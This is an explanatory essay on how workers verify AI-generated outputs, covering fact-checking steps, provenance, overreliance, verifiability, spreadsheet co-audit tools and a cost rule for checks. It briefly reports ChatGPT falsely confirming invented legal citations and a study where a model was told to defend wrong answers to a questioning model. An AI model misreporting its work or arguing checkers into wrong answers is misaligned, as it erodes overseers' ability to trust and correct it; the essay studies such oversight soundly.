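# Whether People Can Check AI Outputs at Work: Interfaces, Evidence and the Cost of Auditing

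## What checking an AI output involves

Generative AI systems draft reports, answer questions about documents and carry out longer tasks at work, and a person usually remains responsible for the result. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) explains that, for legal and reputational reasons, organisations want a "human in the loop" who reviews what the system produces and has the authority to overturn it. That review depends on verification. To verify, or check, an output is to find out whether that particular output, or one claim in it, is correct. Engineers were asking in the 1980s how well people verify the output of decision-support software, and professional fact-checkers have routines for verifying public statements. More recently, researchers have watched people try to verify data analyses that an AI system wrote.

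In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a city's transport department receives a 300-word briefing on electric buses that an AI system wrote from four long reports. The briefing makes 12 factual claims, each with a source link that opens one of the reports at the cited passage. The analyst must sign the briefing before it goes to the head of the department, who will act on it without opening the reports. The seventh claim is "Electric buses cut maintenance costs by 30 per cent."

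### The steps of a check

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten professional fact-checkers from five continents. Drawing on earlier studies, it divides fact-checking into four steps: choosing a claim, searching for evidence, reaching a verdict and writing it up. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes software that follows nearly the same order. The analyst's last step is different because she has to correct a document, while a fact-checker publishes an article about it. It also helps to separate comparing a claim with its evidence from deciding what to do about it, which gives five steps: choose a claim, find the evidence, compare the two, decide what to do and repair the document.

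**Choosing a claim** takes care because one sentence can hold several claims, and many claims depend on the surrounding text. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes an experimental tool for readers of data-driven articles. The tool begins by resolving references so that the claim can stand alone. For claim 7, the analyst would have to establish whose buses, which costs and what period the claim refers to. She also needs to know what the head of department will use the briefing for, since that determines which errors would cause harm.

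Checking the 12 claims does not show what the briefing leaves out. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper on tools for double-checking AI-generated content, lists leaving important information out of a summary among the mistakes a user should look for. If the fourth report found that battery replacement wipes out the savings and the briefing never mentioned it, all 12 claims could still pass. To catch the omission, the analyst must start from the reports and check whether their important findings appear in the briefing.

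**Finding the evidence** takes less work with a source link, provided that following the link is easier than redoing the research. She needs access to the edition of the report that the system used, and to enough of the surrounding pages to understand the passage. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scientist who gets 10 to 50 references from ten minutes of AI-assisted searching is spared the preselection but still has to read them.

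**Comparing** the claim with the passage is the step that requires the most judgment. *PANINI-DR* (2026), an automated research system, uses fixed rules to confirm that an answer is of the right type and has evidence attached. It uses a language model to judge whether the passage supports the answer, because this takes interpretation, for example of whether a date is the birth date of the right person. Claim 7 is similarly hard to check. The linked passage reports a two-year trial of 40 new buses on flat routes, in which maintenance cost 30 per cent less than for diesel buses. The claim gives the same figure but applies it to electric buses in general, including older buses and those on hilly routes.

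*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a theoretical preprint on how people learn to judge claims, lists four common ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. It may infer a cause from an association, extend a finding to people nobody studied, treat a proxy measure as the outcome that matters, or assume an effect holds beyond the dose, duration or setting tested. Claim 7 has the last of these faults. Readers will miss it if they only check that the figures match, but they will probably notice it if they know that maintenance bills grow as buses age.

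**Deciding** has three possible outcomes, which Trattner calls accepting, rejecting and withholding judgment. His example is a sports drink that helped trained athletes in a trial. The trial does not show what the drink does for people who rarely exercise, so the right response to a claim about them is to withhold judgment. Claim 7 is in the same position because the passage neither contradicts it nor establishes it for the whole fleet. The analyst therefore needs a standard for how much support is enough, and permission to leave a claim unresolved.

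Trattner defines a check as an attempt to judge an output by examining the evidence. An attempt that reaches the wrong verdict still counts, but copying a correct verdict from the assistant does not. Full verification also requires the attempt to succeed. The distinction between attempting and copying matters to anyone who counts checks, because a signature on the briefing looks the same whether the analyst opened 12 passages or none.

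**Repair** is the last step, and it can lead to more checking. Gordon and colleagues describe work with an AI assistant as a cycle of prompt, response and audit, in which the user may be satisfied, find a mistake, or discover that the original request was wrong. The analyst can edit claim 7 by hand in a minute so that it covers only the trial. If she instead asks the system to rewrite the briefing, sentences she has already checked may change.

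Gordon and colleagues use *audit* to mean a systematic review of one AI response. More broadly, an audit is a review of outputs, or of the process behind them, against evidence, during the work or afterwards. Testing claim 7 is verification. Going through the whole briefing is an audit, and so is pulling 20 of last month's briefings and testing a sample of claims from each. An *algorithmic audit*, as Gordon and colleagues point out, is different. In it, an organisation examines whether an AI system as a whole meets its standards, but a system that passes can still get claim 7 wrong.

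### Output, evidence and process

The analyst can check the output, the evidence or the process. To check the output alone, she can see whether the percentages add up or whether claim 3 contradicts claim 9. This is quick, but it would not reveal the problem with claim 7. To check the evidence, she can examine the passages from the reports and, if she doubts the reports themselves, the data behind them. To check the process, she can look at which reports the system opened, what it searched for and whether it reached the end of the fourth report.

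In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check prepared AI-generated analyses that included code, plain-language explanations, data tables and charts. Participants often began with the procedure ("what did the AI do?") and turned to the data once something looked wrong. An invented example in the paper illustrates why checking the procedure alone may not be enough. A man asks an assistant how many items bought in November were returned. It answers five, and he accepts this after reading its explanation and skimming the code. Two colleagues who did the analysis themselves got two. They had counted distinct products, while the assistant's code ran properly but answered a different question by counting units.

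Specialists may check the evidence no matter how the AI's process looked. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), all ten participants used images to check an AI agent's work, more often than any other resource. "With or without agents the verification always comes down to look at the image," one of them said. Both studies are small, and both gave people evidence that they could inspect on a screen, which is easier than checking four long reports.

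Several kinds of record can help with evidence and process, and people easily confuse them. *Provenance* is the record of a claim or result's sources, inputs and processing steps. For claim 7, it would name the report, its edition, the page, and any rewriting between the passage and the finished sentence. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard for such records from the web standards body W3C, notes that a process may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the system may have opened the second report but written claim 7 from something its model learned in training. A source link is *faithful* only if it reflects what produced the claim.

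An *explanation* is an account shown to the user of why the system gave its answer, such as a note under claim 7 that the figure comes from the largest available trial. It can also be unfaithful. The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that trace the reasoning, point to specific evidence, and flag uncertainty and gaps, which would give them something to test.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. A *trace* is the time-ordered log of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and messages. If an agent wrote the briefing, its trace might show that the fourth report failed to load, which no source link would reveal. But the analyst could not tell from the trace whether claim 7 is true.

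### Why the text gives few clues

A system like the one in the example first searches the reports for passages that resemble the request and adds them to the language model's input. The model then writes the briefing one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The passages make sentences that agree with them more likely, but no step in the writing compares a finished sentence with its source. Confining the system to known documents helps the checker, as *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues in connection with AI study materials, because she only has to compare the output with a fixed set of sources. This restriction also reduces invented content but does not eliminate it.

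An AI's sound and faulty sentences tend to read alike because the same procedure produces both. A colleague who had skimmed the second report might instead have written something vague or left a query in the margin. Gordon and colleagues observe that people check human writing with some idea of the author's intentions and usual failings, and that AI errors have no motive to infer. *HAIF* (2026), a proposal for organising teams that work with AI, argues that polish makes the problem worse because reviewers scrutinise work less when it looks finished, and that finding the faults takes the same skills the organisation hoped to use less.

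Asking an AI system whether it is right is a poor substitute for checking its output. Gordon and colleagues describe a lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases in its draft were real. It wrongly replied that they were, he filed the document, and the judge fined him. A separate checking program with access to the sources has more information to use. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that someone must still verify the result of a delegated check, and that the final check falls to a human reviewer because accountability rests with a person.

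### Trust and reliance

With so little to go on in the text, the analyst may fall back on her opinion of the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", since workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do. An analyst who has little trust in the system but only five minutes before the meeting may still rely on it completely and sign the briefing unread.

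A staff survey about trust therefore cannot measure how many wrong claims people accept. Measuring that requires comparing what they accepted with what was correct. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. If 11 of the 12 claims are sound and the analyst accepts them all, she has overrelied once, and her 11 correct decisions are no evidence that she can tell a sound claim from a faulty one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experimental papers that measured reliance case by case, but 20 of them tested novices, so there is much less evidence about people doing their own jobs.

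### Responsibility without control

By signing, the analyst becomes answerable for 12 claims she did not write. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described the problem with this arrangement in expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis or other solution. He used a hypothetical "computer consultant" as his main example. It asks for data and offers a solution, and the user may request a justification before accepting or overriding it. That leaves the person to fetch data and filter out bad answers.

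Woods doubted that the user's authority to override the machine meant much in practice. Someone who carries the responsibility but can only accept or reject the machine's output is in what he called a responsibility/authority double bind. The user may reject everything, if necessary by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, or may stop deciding because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious. Woods noted that people who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid the bind because they generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

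Woods invented the consultant, but he cited earlier reports of the same difficulty with simpler decision aids and industrial control systems. He also acknowledged that very little was known about how well people distinguish good machine answers from bad ones. One plausible method is to work out one's own answer and compare it with the machine's, but this duplicates the machine's work. The analyst would have to read four reports and write the briefing herself. Woods preferred machines that supply information or criticise a person's plan, leaving the person to solve the problem.

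Unlike Woods's user, the analyst can open the passage and rewrite claim 7 without refusing the whole briefing. How much that helps depends on how much time she has and whether her department would tolerate a late or shorter briefing. She cannot check everything, and a check is worthwhile only when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort it takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists reasons a workflow may gain little from including a human: the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check, or has no authority to stop the work.

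Some jobs come close to Woods's worst case. In the finance workplaces that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes, the AI system had authority over the consequential decision, and staff had to explain it to customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who goes through 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day and approves harmful ones. It uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure but lacked the authority or the information to prevent it. The book argues that under European data protection law, the organisation remains accountable whatever the reviewer approved. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work.

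## What makes an output easy or hard to check

The most laborious way to check a machine's answer is to work out one's own, the method Woods considered. Some outputs are easier to check because testing the answer takes much less effort than producing it. *Verifiability* is how quickly and reliably a given person can verify an output with the information they have. It varies with the task, the evidence attached to the answer and what the person already knows.

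### Answers that are quicker to test than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a theory of AI explanations on this difference in effort. Fok and Weld consider a person who receives an AI recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final decision. They argue that the explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. By "helps" they mean that it produces *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

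Their main example is a maze. A person asks the AI whether a valid path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes or no. If she gets only that answer, she must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer if the path is valid and otherwise solves the maze herself.

Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. The finished colouring is a *certificate*, evidence that makes the answer "yes" quick to confirm. The path drawn through the maze is also a certificate in this sense.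 Computers can solve mazes easily, so the analogy is about the effort a person saves.

A certificate can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone accepts the correct answers and labels the rest of the images herself, so her expected accuracy rises to 82 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Someone who is 50 per cent accurate alone reaches 55 per cent. The gains are small because people still have to find the right answer themselves whenever the certificate shows them that the AI is wrong.

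The certificate can confirm the answer even if it isn't faithful to how the AI got it. If the AI guessed "yes" and drew the path afterwards, a person could still check the answer by tracing the path.

Most explanations that researchers have tested describe the AI's reasoning but don't verify its answer. A common type, *feature importance*, shows which parts of the input influenced the AI most. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI wrongly classifies as positive. The reviewer starts by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise makes "positive" look reasonable, and a person can find the mistake only by doing the original task of reading the whole review.

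Sometimes an explanation exposes bad reasoning, as when it shows that a lung cancer classifier relied on a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

A certificate is also useless to someone who cannot recognise a solution. Fok and Weld draw here on psychological research into how one group member persuades the others that an answer is correct. In 1980 Laughlin and Adamopoulos named four conditions for this: the group shares a language or mathematical system, it has enough information, the other members know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The analyst with the electric bus briefing would fail the third condition on claim 7 if she did not know that older buses cost more to maintain.

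### How well the studies support the thesis

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from 25 papers. People with explanations did not achieve complementary performance in 21 of them. They did in five, and in all five the explanation let them verify the AI's answer. One of the five was a set of maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, and the other four involved answering questions.

The results for the remaining three tasks are ambiguous. People with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Two of these tasks, sentiment classification and logical reasoning, come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues deliberately used an AI about as accurate as their participants. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had improved results only when the AI alone beat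 both the unaided person and the person-AI team, so people could have gained just by agreeing with the AI more often.

None of the 24 tasks outside the successful group had an explanation that Fok and Weld classed as allowing verification. A division this neat calls for caution, because they chose the studies and judged the explanations themselves when the results were already public, and they don't describe a systematic search or independent coders. Some of the judgements were also close. For example, two of the studies gave people written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld classed only the one with interactive rationales as allowing verification. It was also the only one of the two to achieve complementary performance.

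The successful and unsuccessful tasks in the table also differ in several ways at once. Of the 21 unsuccessful tasks, 17 used feature importance, while none of the successful ones did. Many of the unsuccessful tasks were predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, that no explanation could have settled. The pattern fits the thesis, but it could also mean that people work well with AI on questions whose answers can be found. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary only how easily people can check the explanation.

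There is also a theoretical objection, that a decision can improve without anyone verifying anything. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it raises the expected result of a decision. In its example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not doing one scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose an explanation points her to a shadow on the scan and correctly raises her estimate of the probability of disease from 0.4 to 0.6. The biopsy now has an expected score of 0.6, against 0.5 for not doing one, so the explanation has improved her decision even though the diagnosis is still uncertain.

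Fok and Weld's "only" therefore seems too strong in principle, though the exceptions may be uncommon in practice. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. They also prove that an explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction gives a perfect reasoner no new information. Such an explanation can help people only by sparing them work they would otherwise do badly or not at all.

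Fok and Weld limited their thesis to single decisions. Explanations may be more useful for debugging, audits of whole systems and scientific discovery, which they left out. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw explanations of an AI classifier and then described the rule they thought it followed. Fourteen people identified the rule when the explanations were 100 per cent correct and 17 did when they were 85 per cent correct, but only four did at 70 per cent and two at 55 per cent. Knowing the rule would help a developer fix the classifier, even if it did not show whether a particular answer was right.

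Improving an AI does not necessarily make its answers easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's written justification helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a reader gets no credit for simply accepting everything from a usually correct model. It also gives equal weight to answers the reader judged correctly before seeing the justification and answers the reader misjudged. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot.

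Language models did most of the judging in that study. The 19 students who also took part were slightly less accurate with justifications than without them. Rewording the justifications did not help, but it did help to add information from outside them, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the result of an external fact-check.

### What one example can prove

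A path drawn through the maze can prove that the answer is "yes", because one working path is enough to show that a way out exists. If the path runs into a wall, the person checking it learns only that this path fails, and another might succeed. To confirm a "no", she would need different evidence, such as an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit.

A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which has the shortest route from the start. They conjecture that drawing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two routes. They think drawing the shortest path to each exit would produce complementary performance. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest, because a drawn path cannot show that no shorter one exists.

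One counterexample refutes a claim about every case, but any number of favourable examples may leave it unproved. For example, a single failed test shows that a program does not handle all inputs, provided the test itself is right, but a hundred passed tests do not show that it handles the untested inputs.

A quotation can show that a report contains a finding, but it can't show that a summary of the report leaves out nothing important.

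An analyst can come closest to proving that a briefing is complete by checking it against a list of each report's main findings, made before the analyst reads the briefing. But someone has to compile the list and decide which findings matter, and if the AI system that wrote the briefing does this, it may leave the same finding out of both.

### Six kinds of output

Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, and partial evidence can suffice if it makes checking easy enough. They suggest that a path drawn 90 per cent of the way through a maze might still help. This table lists outputs roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

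| Output | What could serve as a certificate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | A passage in a trusted source that states the answer | Whether the source is right |
| Code with tests | Tests that the person understands and can run | Inputs that no test covers |
| Spreadsheet formula | Intermediate results for rows the person can work out by hand | Unusual rows, and whether the formula answers the right question |
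| Summary | A passage for each claim and an independent inventory of findings | Whether the emphasis is fair and the inventory complete |
| Forecast | Nothing before the event; a record of similar forecasts is partial evidence | Whether this forecast will come true |
| Judgement of risk | Nothing for a single case; observed rates in many similar cases are partial evidence | Whether this case resembles the others |

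Which kinds of output are easiest to check can change with the circumstances. "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" takes seconds to check against an encyclopedia, but a factual answer with no available source may be impossible to check. Gordon and colleagues note that a sorting program can be written in endless ways and still be definitely right or wrong, while errors in several hundred lines of data analysis code may be hard to spot. How well tests check code depends a lot on who wrote them. If the AI system misunderstood the request, its own tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the faulty code may pass them.

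People cannot check a forecast when it is made, because the evidence does not exist yet. Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose that a system should also make predictions that people can verify. For example, a system that forecasts a department's maintenance costs for next year could also estimate last year's from earlier data, and the department could compare the estimate with its accounts. If both predictions draw on the same abilities and the system had not already seen last year's figure, an accurate estimate would make the forecast more credible, though it would not verify it.

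Judgements of risk are even harder to check, because the outcome may not show whether the judgement was right. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Sometimes the outcome never becomes known. In the biopsy example, a physician who decides against the procedure does not learn whether the patient had the disease.

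### Tools for checking spreadsheets

Software can make an output easier to check by producing evidence that the person can evaluate. Gordon and colleagues call such software *co-audit tools* and describe two that Microsoft Research built for people who request spreadsheet calculations in ordinary language. In both cases the AI system writes the calculation as Python code, which many of these users cannot read.

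The first uses a technique called *grounded abstraction matching*, which translates the code back into plain steps. In one example, a user asks for average monthly sales. The system replies that it will create a new column and fill it with "Column sales divided by 12". This calculation is correct only if each row contains a full year's sales. A user whose rows each cover one month can spot the mistake without reading any code, then edit the step and see how the code changes.

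The second tool, ColDeco, breaks a calculation into *helper columns* that show intermediate results, each with a description in ordinary language. It also groups rows by how the program behaves on them, so the user can look at a few rows from each group instead of scrolling through the whole sheet. In one example, a program should build an abbreviation from people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco separates the rows with an abbreviation from those where the program wrongly returns a missing value. The user can then open the helper column that joins the first two initials and look for the step that went wrong.

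Both tools show what the code does, but users still have to compare that with what they wanted. In Gu and colleagues' example of the returned items, the man might have spotted the wrong count in a list of plain steps, or he might have skimmed the list as he skimmed the code. Gordon and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on the checking tool itself, and they do not report how many errors users caught with either tool.

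### Checking by asking questions

A person who cannot check a whole output may be able to ask the system about parts of it and check the replies. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically how much assurance this can give. In computer science, an *interactive proof* is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with time for a limited number of checks.

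The claim stays the same in every round. In each round, the person asks about a detail, the model supplies the relevant records or reasoning, and the person checks them. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim, although it may still be true.

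Passing a check counts as evidence for a claim only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing, regardless of the model's replies. In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that the two sessions featuring a speaker named Lee must not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the *J* requirements fails, so each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking one that fails. She can also ask about anything she finds suspicious, but those questions don't count as further evidence because nobody knows how likely they are to expose an error.

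The model allows for mistakes in checking. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes one round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99, so if the organiser performs at least 90 per cent of checks correctly, this limit is 0.991. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below 5 per cent, she needs 332 passed checks, because 0.991 to the power of 332 is just under 0.05.

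Zhang and colleagues give her a budget of 20 checks. A schedule with a single conflict could pass 20 such checks about 83 per cent of the time, whereas checking all 100 requirements once would reveal any conflict if she made no mistakes. Checking each item once is also better for short documents. The bus briefing has only 12 claims, but because random draws can repeat, the analyst would need 35 error-free random checks to reach the 5 per cent target.

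Extra rounds also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected, since the model may supply the wrong record or the person may misread the right one. If the model always replies adequately and the organiser performs 90 per cent of checks correctly, the formula guarantees a sound schedule only a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 rounds (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). A review therefore needs enough rounds to catch false claims reliably but few enough to let true ones through, and for some tasks no number satisfies both.

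Checking works better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test whether a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can use a randomised test that a wrong product fails at least half the time. In the paper's numerical example, five such tests limit the probability of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent. Redoing the multiplication once limits it only to 6.2 per cent, because the person is more likely to make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method is. Halving the assumed demand of redoing the multiplication lowers its limit to 3.4 per cent, so that both methods meet the 5 per cent target.

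The guarantees depend on several such assumptions. The claim must be definitely true or false, and the records must be accurate. The person's error rate must also stay within its limit at every point in the exchange, even if the model presents accurate information in a confusing way. An average success rate from a user study would not show that the error rate stays within that limit at every point.

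Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model, rather than a human reviewer, questioned the first, without the prescribed checks or the threshold. On 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one pair of models got 93.5 per cent right when the questioner accepted the original answer unchanged, and 51.1 per cent otherwise. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner accepted 12 of 198, or 18 of 198 when they also told it that it faced a smaller model. The same pair did worse on a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, where the questioner accepted 32 per cent of wrong initial answers and only 25 per cent of right ones.

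A proposed experiment would test how well people do by comparing a single review of the whole claim with piecemeal checks of the same evidence, either laid out in advance or supplied on request. Every group would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding records.

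## What a check costs and when it pays

*Verification cost* is the time, effort and expertise needed to complete one check. Finding the right records can take longer than reading them. For claim 7 in the bus briefing, the work includes getting access to the report, finding the relevant passage, reading it, comparing it with the claim, deciding when to stop and correcting the text.

### Where the time goes

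A source link saves most of the time the analyst would spend finding the relevant passage. Without one, she has to search four long reports for "30 per cent", which may appear in several of them, or in none if the source says "nearly a third". Getting access is a separate step, since a link doesn't help if it leads to a login page and she has no account. But she only has to get access once per report, and every other claim that cites the same report then takes less work to check.

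Reading takes seconds if she needs only the sentence with the figure, and perhaps a minute or two if she needs the description of the trial. If an agent wrote the briefing, she may also have a long trace to read. Comparing takes expertise as well as time.

The time needed to decide when to stop searching is the hardest to predict. She can stop once she finds the passage. If she finds nothing, either the reports don't support the claim or she used the wrong search term, and she could spend an hour trying to find out which. So without links, the claims the system invented may take the longest to check. Repair time can also grow. If the briefing recommends buying buses because of the savings in claim 7, she has to rewrite the recommendation too.

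### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. If the analyst signs without checking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks, she spends *c* and the errors she misses still cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. Checking is better when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

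In this formula, *L* is the loss she avoids minus the time the repair takes. Repair time is included in *L* because she repairs only the claims that turn out to be wrong.

Suppose that one claim in 20 is wrong, that a check catches four errors in five, and that catching an error saves 60 minutes of corrections and meetings. Each check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile if the reader can open a linked passage and read it in half a minute, but not if finding the passage in a PDF takes six minutes. Checking 12 claims would save an average of 28.8 minutes of later work, and would take six minutes with links or 72 minutes with PDF searches.

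With the other values unchanged, the six-minute search would be worthwhile only if more than one claim in eight were wrong, or if the loss from an error exceeded two and a half hours. The loss could easily be that large if the department buys buses because of a wrong claim, so the analyst should estimate *L* separately for each claim. The half-minute check is worthwhile unless the system is so accurate that no more than about one claim in 100 is wrong.

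The time needed to obtain a source can make checking worthwhile only when several claims cite it. Suppose the analyst needs five minutes to obtain a report and half a minute to check each claim against it. If three claims cite the report, checking them all takes 6.5 minutes and is worth 7.2 minutes, so the checks are worthwhile. If only one claim cites it, the check takes 5.5 minutes and is worth 2.4.

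An interface mainly changes *c* and *d*. Links and highlighting lower *c*, and showing the text around a passage can raise *d*. A better display of the same briefing doesn't change *p*, because how often the claims are wrong depends on the AI system and the task. *L* depends on what people do with the briefing, although software can reduce it by making actions easy to undo.

A faster check may also catch fewer errors. Suppose half a minute is only enough to see that the passage contains the figure, and that this catches three errors in ten. The glance is worth 0.9 minutes, which is still more than the time it takes. Reading the rest of the page raises *d* to 0.8, which is worth another 1.5 minutes, so the analyst should read on if it takes less time than that. She would learn from the rest of the page that the trial used new buses on flat routes.

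The rule leaves out false alarms. If she wrongly doubts one sound claim in 20 and spends ten minutes on each of those, the average check takes almost half a minute longer. She also has to guess *p* and *d*. She may get a rough idea of *p* from past briefings, but *d* is harder to estimate because errors that reviewers miss go uncounted unless someone finds them later.

Accepting a claim unchecked loses three minutes on average (0.05 × 60), so if the claim is worth less than that to the reader, she can delete it instead of checking or accepting it.

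### When the checker bears only part of the loss

Other people may lose most of the 60 minutes. Suppose the analyst loses only 15, and the head of department and her staff lose the rest. A check then saves the analyst 0.05 × 0.8 × 15 = 0.6 minutes on average, while saving the department as a whole 2.4 minutes. The analyst still has a slight reason to make a half-minute check. A one-minute check would take the analyst more time than it saves them, even though the department would benefit.

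The same is true of every check that takes between 0.6 and 2.4 minutes. The department could set aside paid time for these checks, so that they no longer compete with the analyst's other deadlines. It could also hold her responsible for more of the loss, but if her deadlines stayed the same, she might work late or stop using the system. Shortening a check to less than 0.6 minutes would avoid the conflict, because the check would then be worthwhile for both the analyst and the department.

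### Experiments on effort and reward

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes to test whether people actually weigh effort against benefits in this way. They propose that people weigh the effort of doing a task alone or verifying the AI's answer against the option of accepting the answer, which takes almost no effort.

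They ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online in the United States. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Whenever it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Among those who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either of these sizes but reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this is because checking the path takes only a little less work than solving a small maze, but much less than solving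 a large one.

In the second experiment, some people got the same path as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path. In an unplanned comparison, written directions were no better than no explanation. The directions and the highlighted path contained the same information, so the difference in results between them came from the work of following the directions.

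| Maze | Change | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | Adding a highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | Adding a highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Adding a highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Highlighted path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Highlighted path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
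| Hard | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. They show the direction of each effect and how certain it is, but not how many wrong answers people accepted. Where the interval includes zero, it is unclear whether overreliance fell.

The third experiment made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where it would have crossed a wall, and for another 15, the part beyond the wall turned blue. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong suggestion. The test was exploratory and small, but it suggests that overreliance can fall to zero when an error is impossible to miss.

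In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher. Under the decision rule, someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five gains at most 10 cents from a check at the high rate and 0.2 cents at the low rate. Basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so these gains equal the pay for about 30 seconds of work at the high rate and less than one second at the low rate.

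Participants in the first three experiments received no bonus, but highlighting still reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, so they must have had reasons other than money to check. Some said they enjoyed the task, and others may have wanted to do it properly. At work, *L* may likewise include pride and reputation, which are hard to express in minutes.

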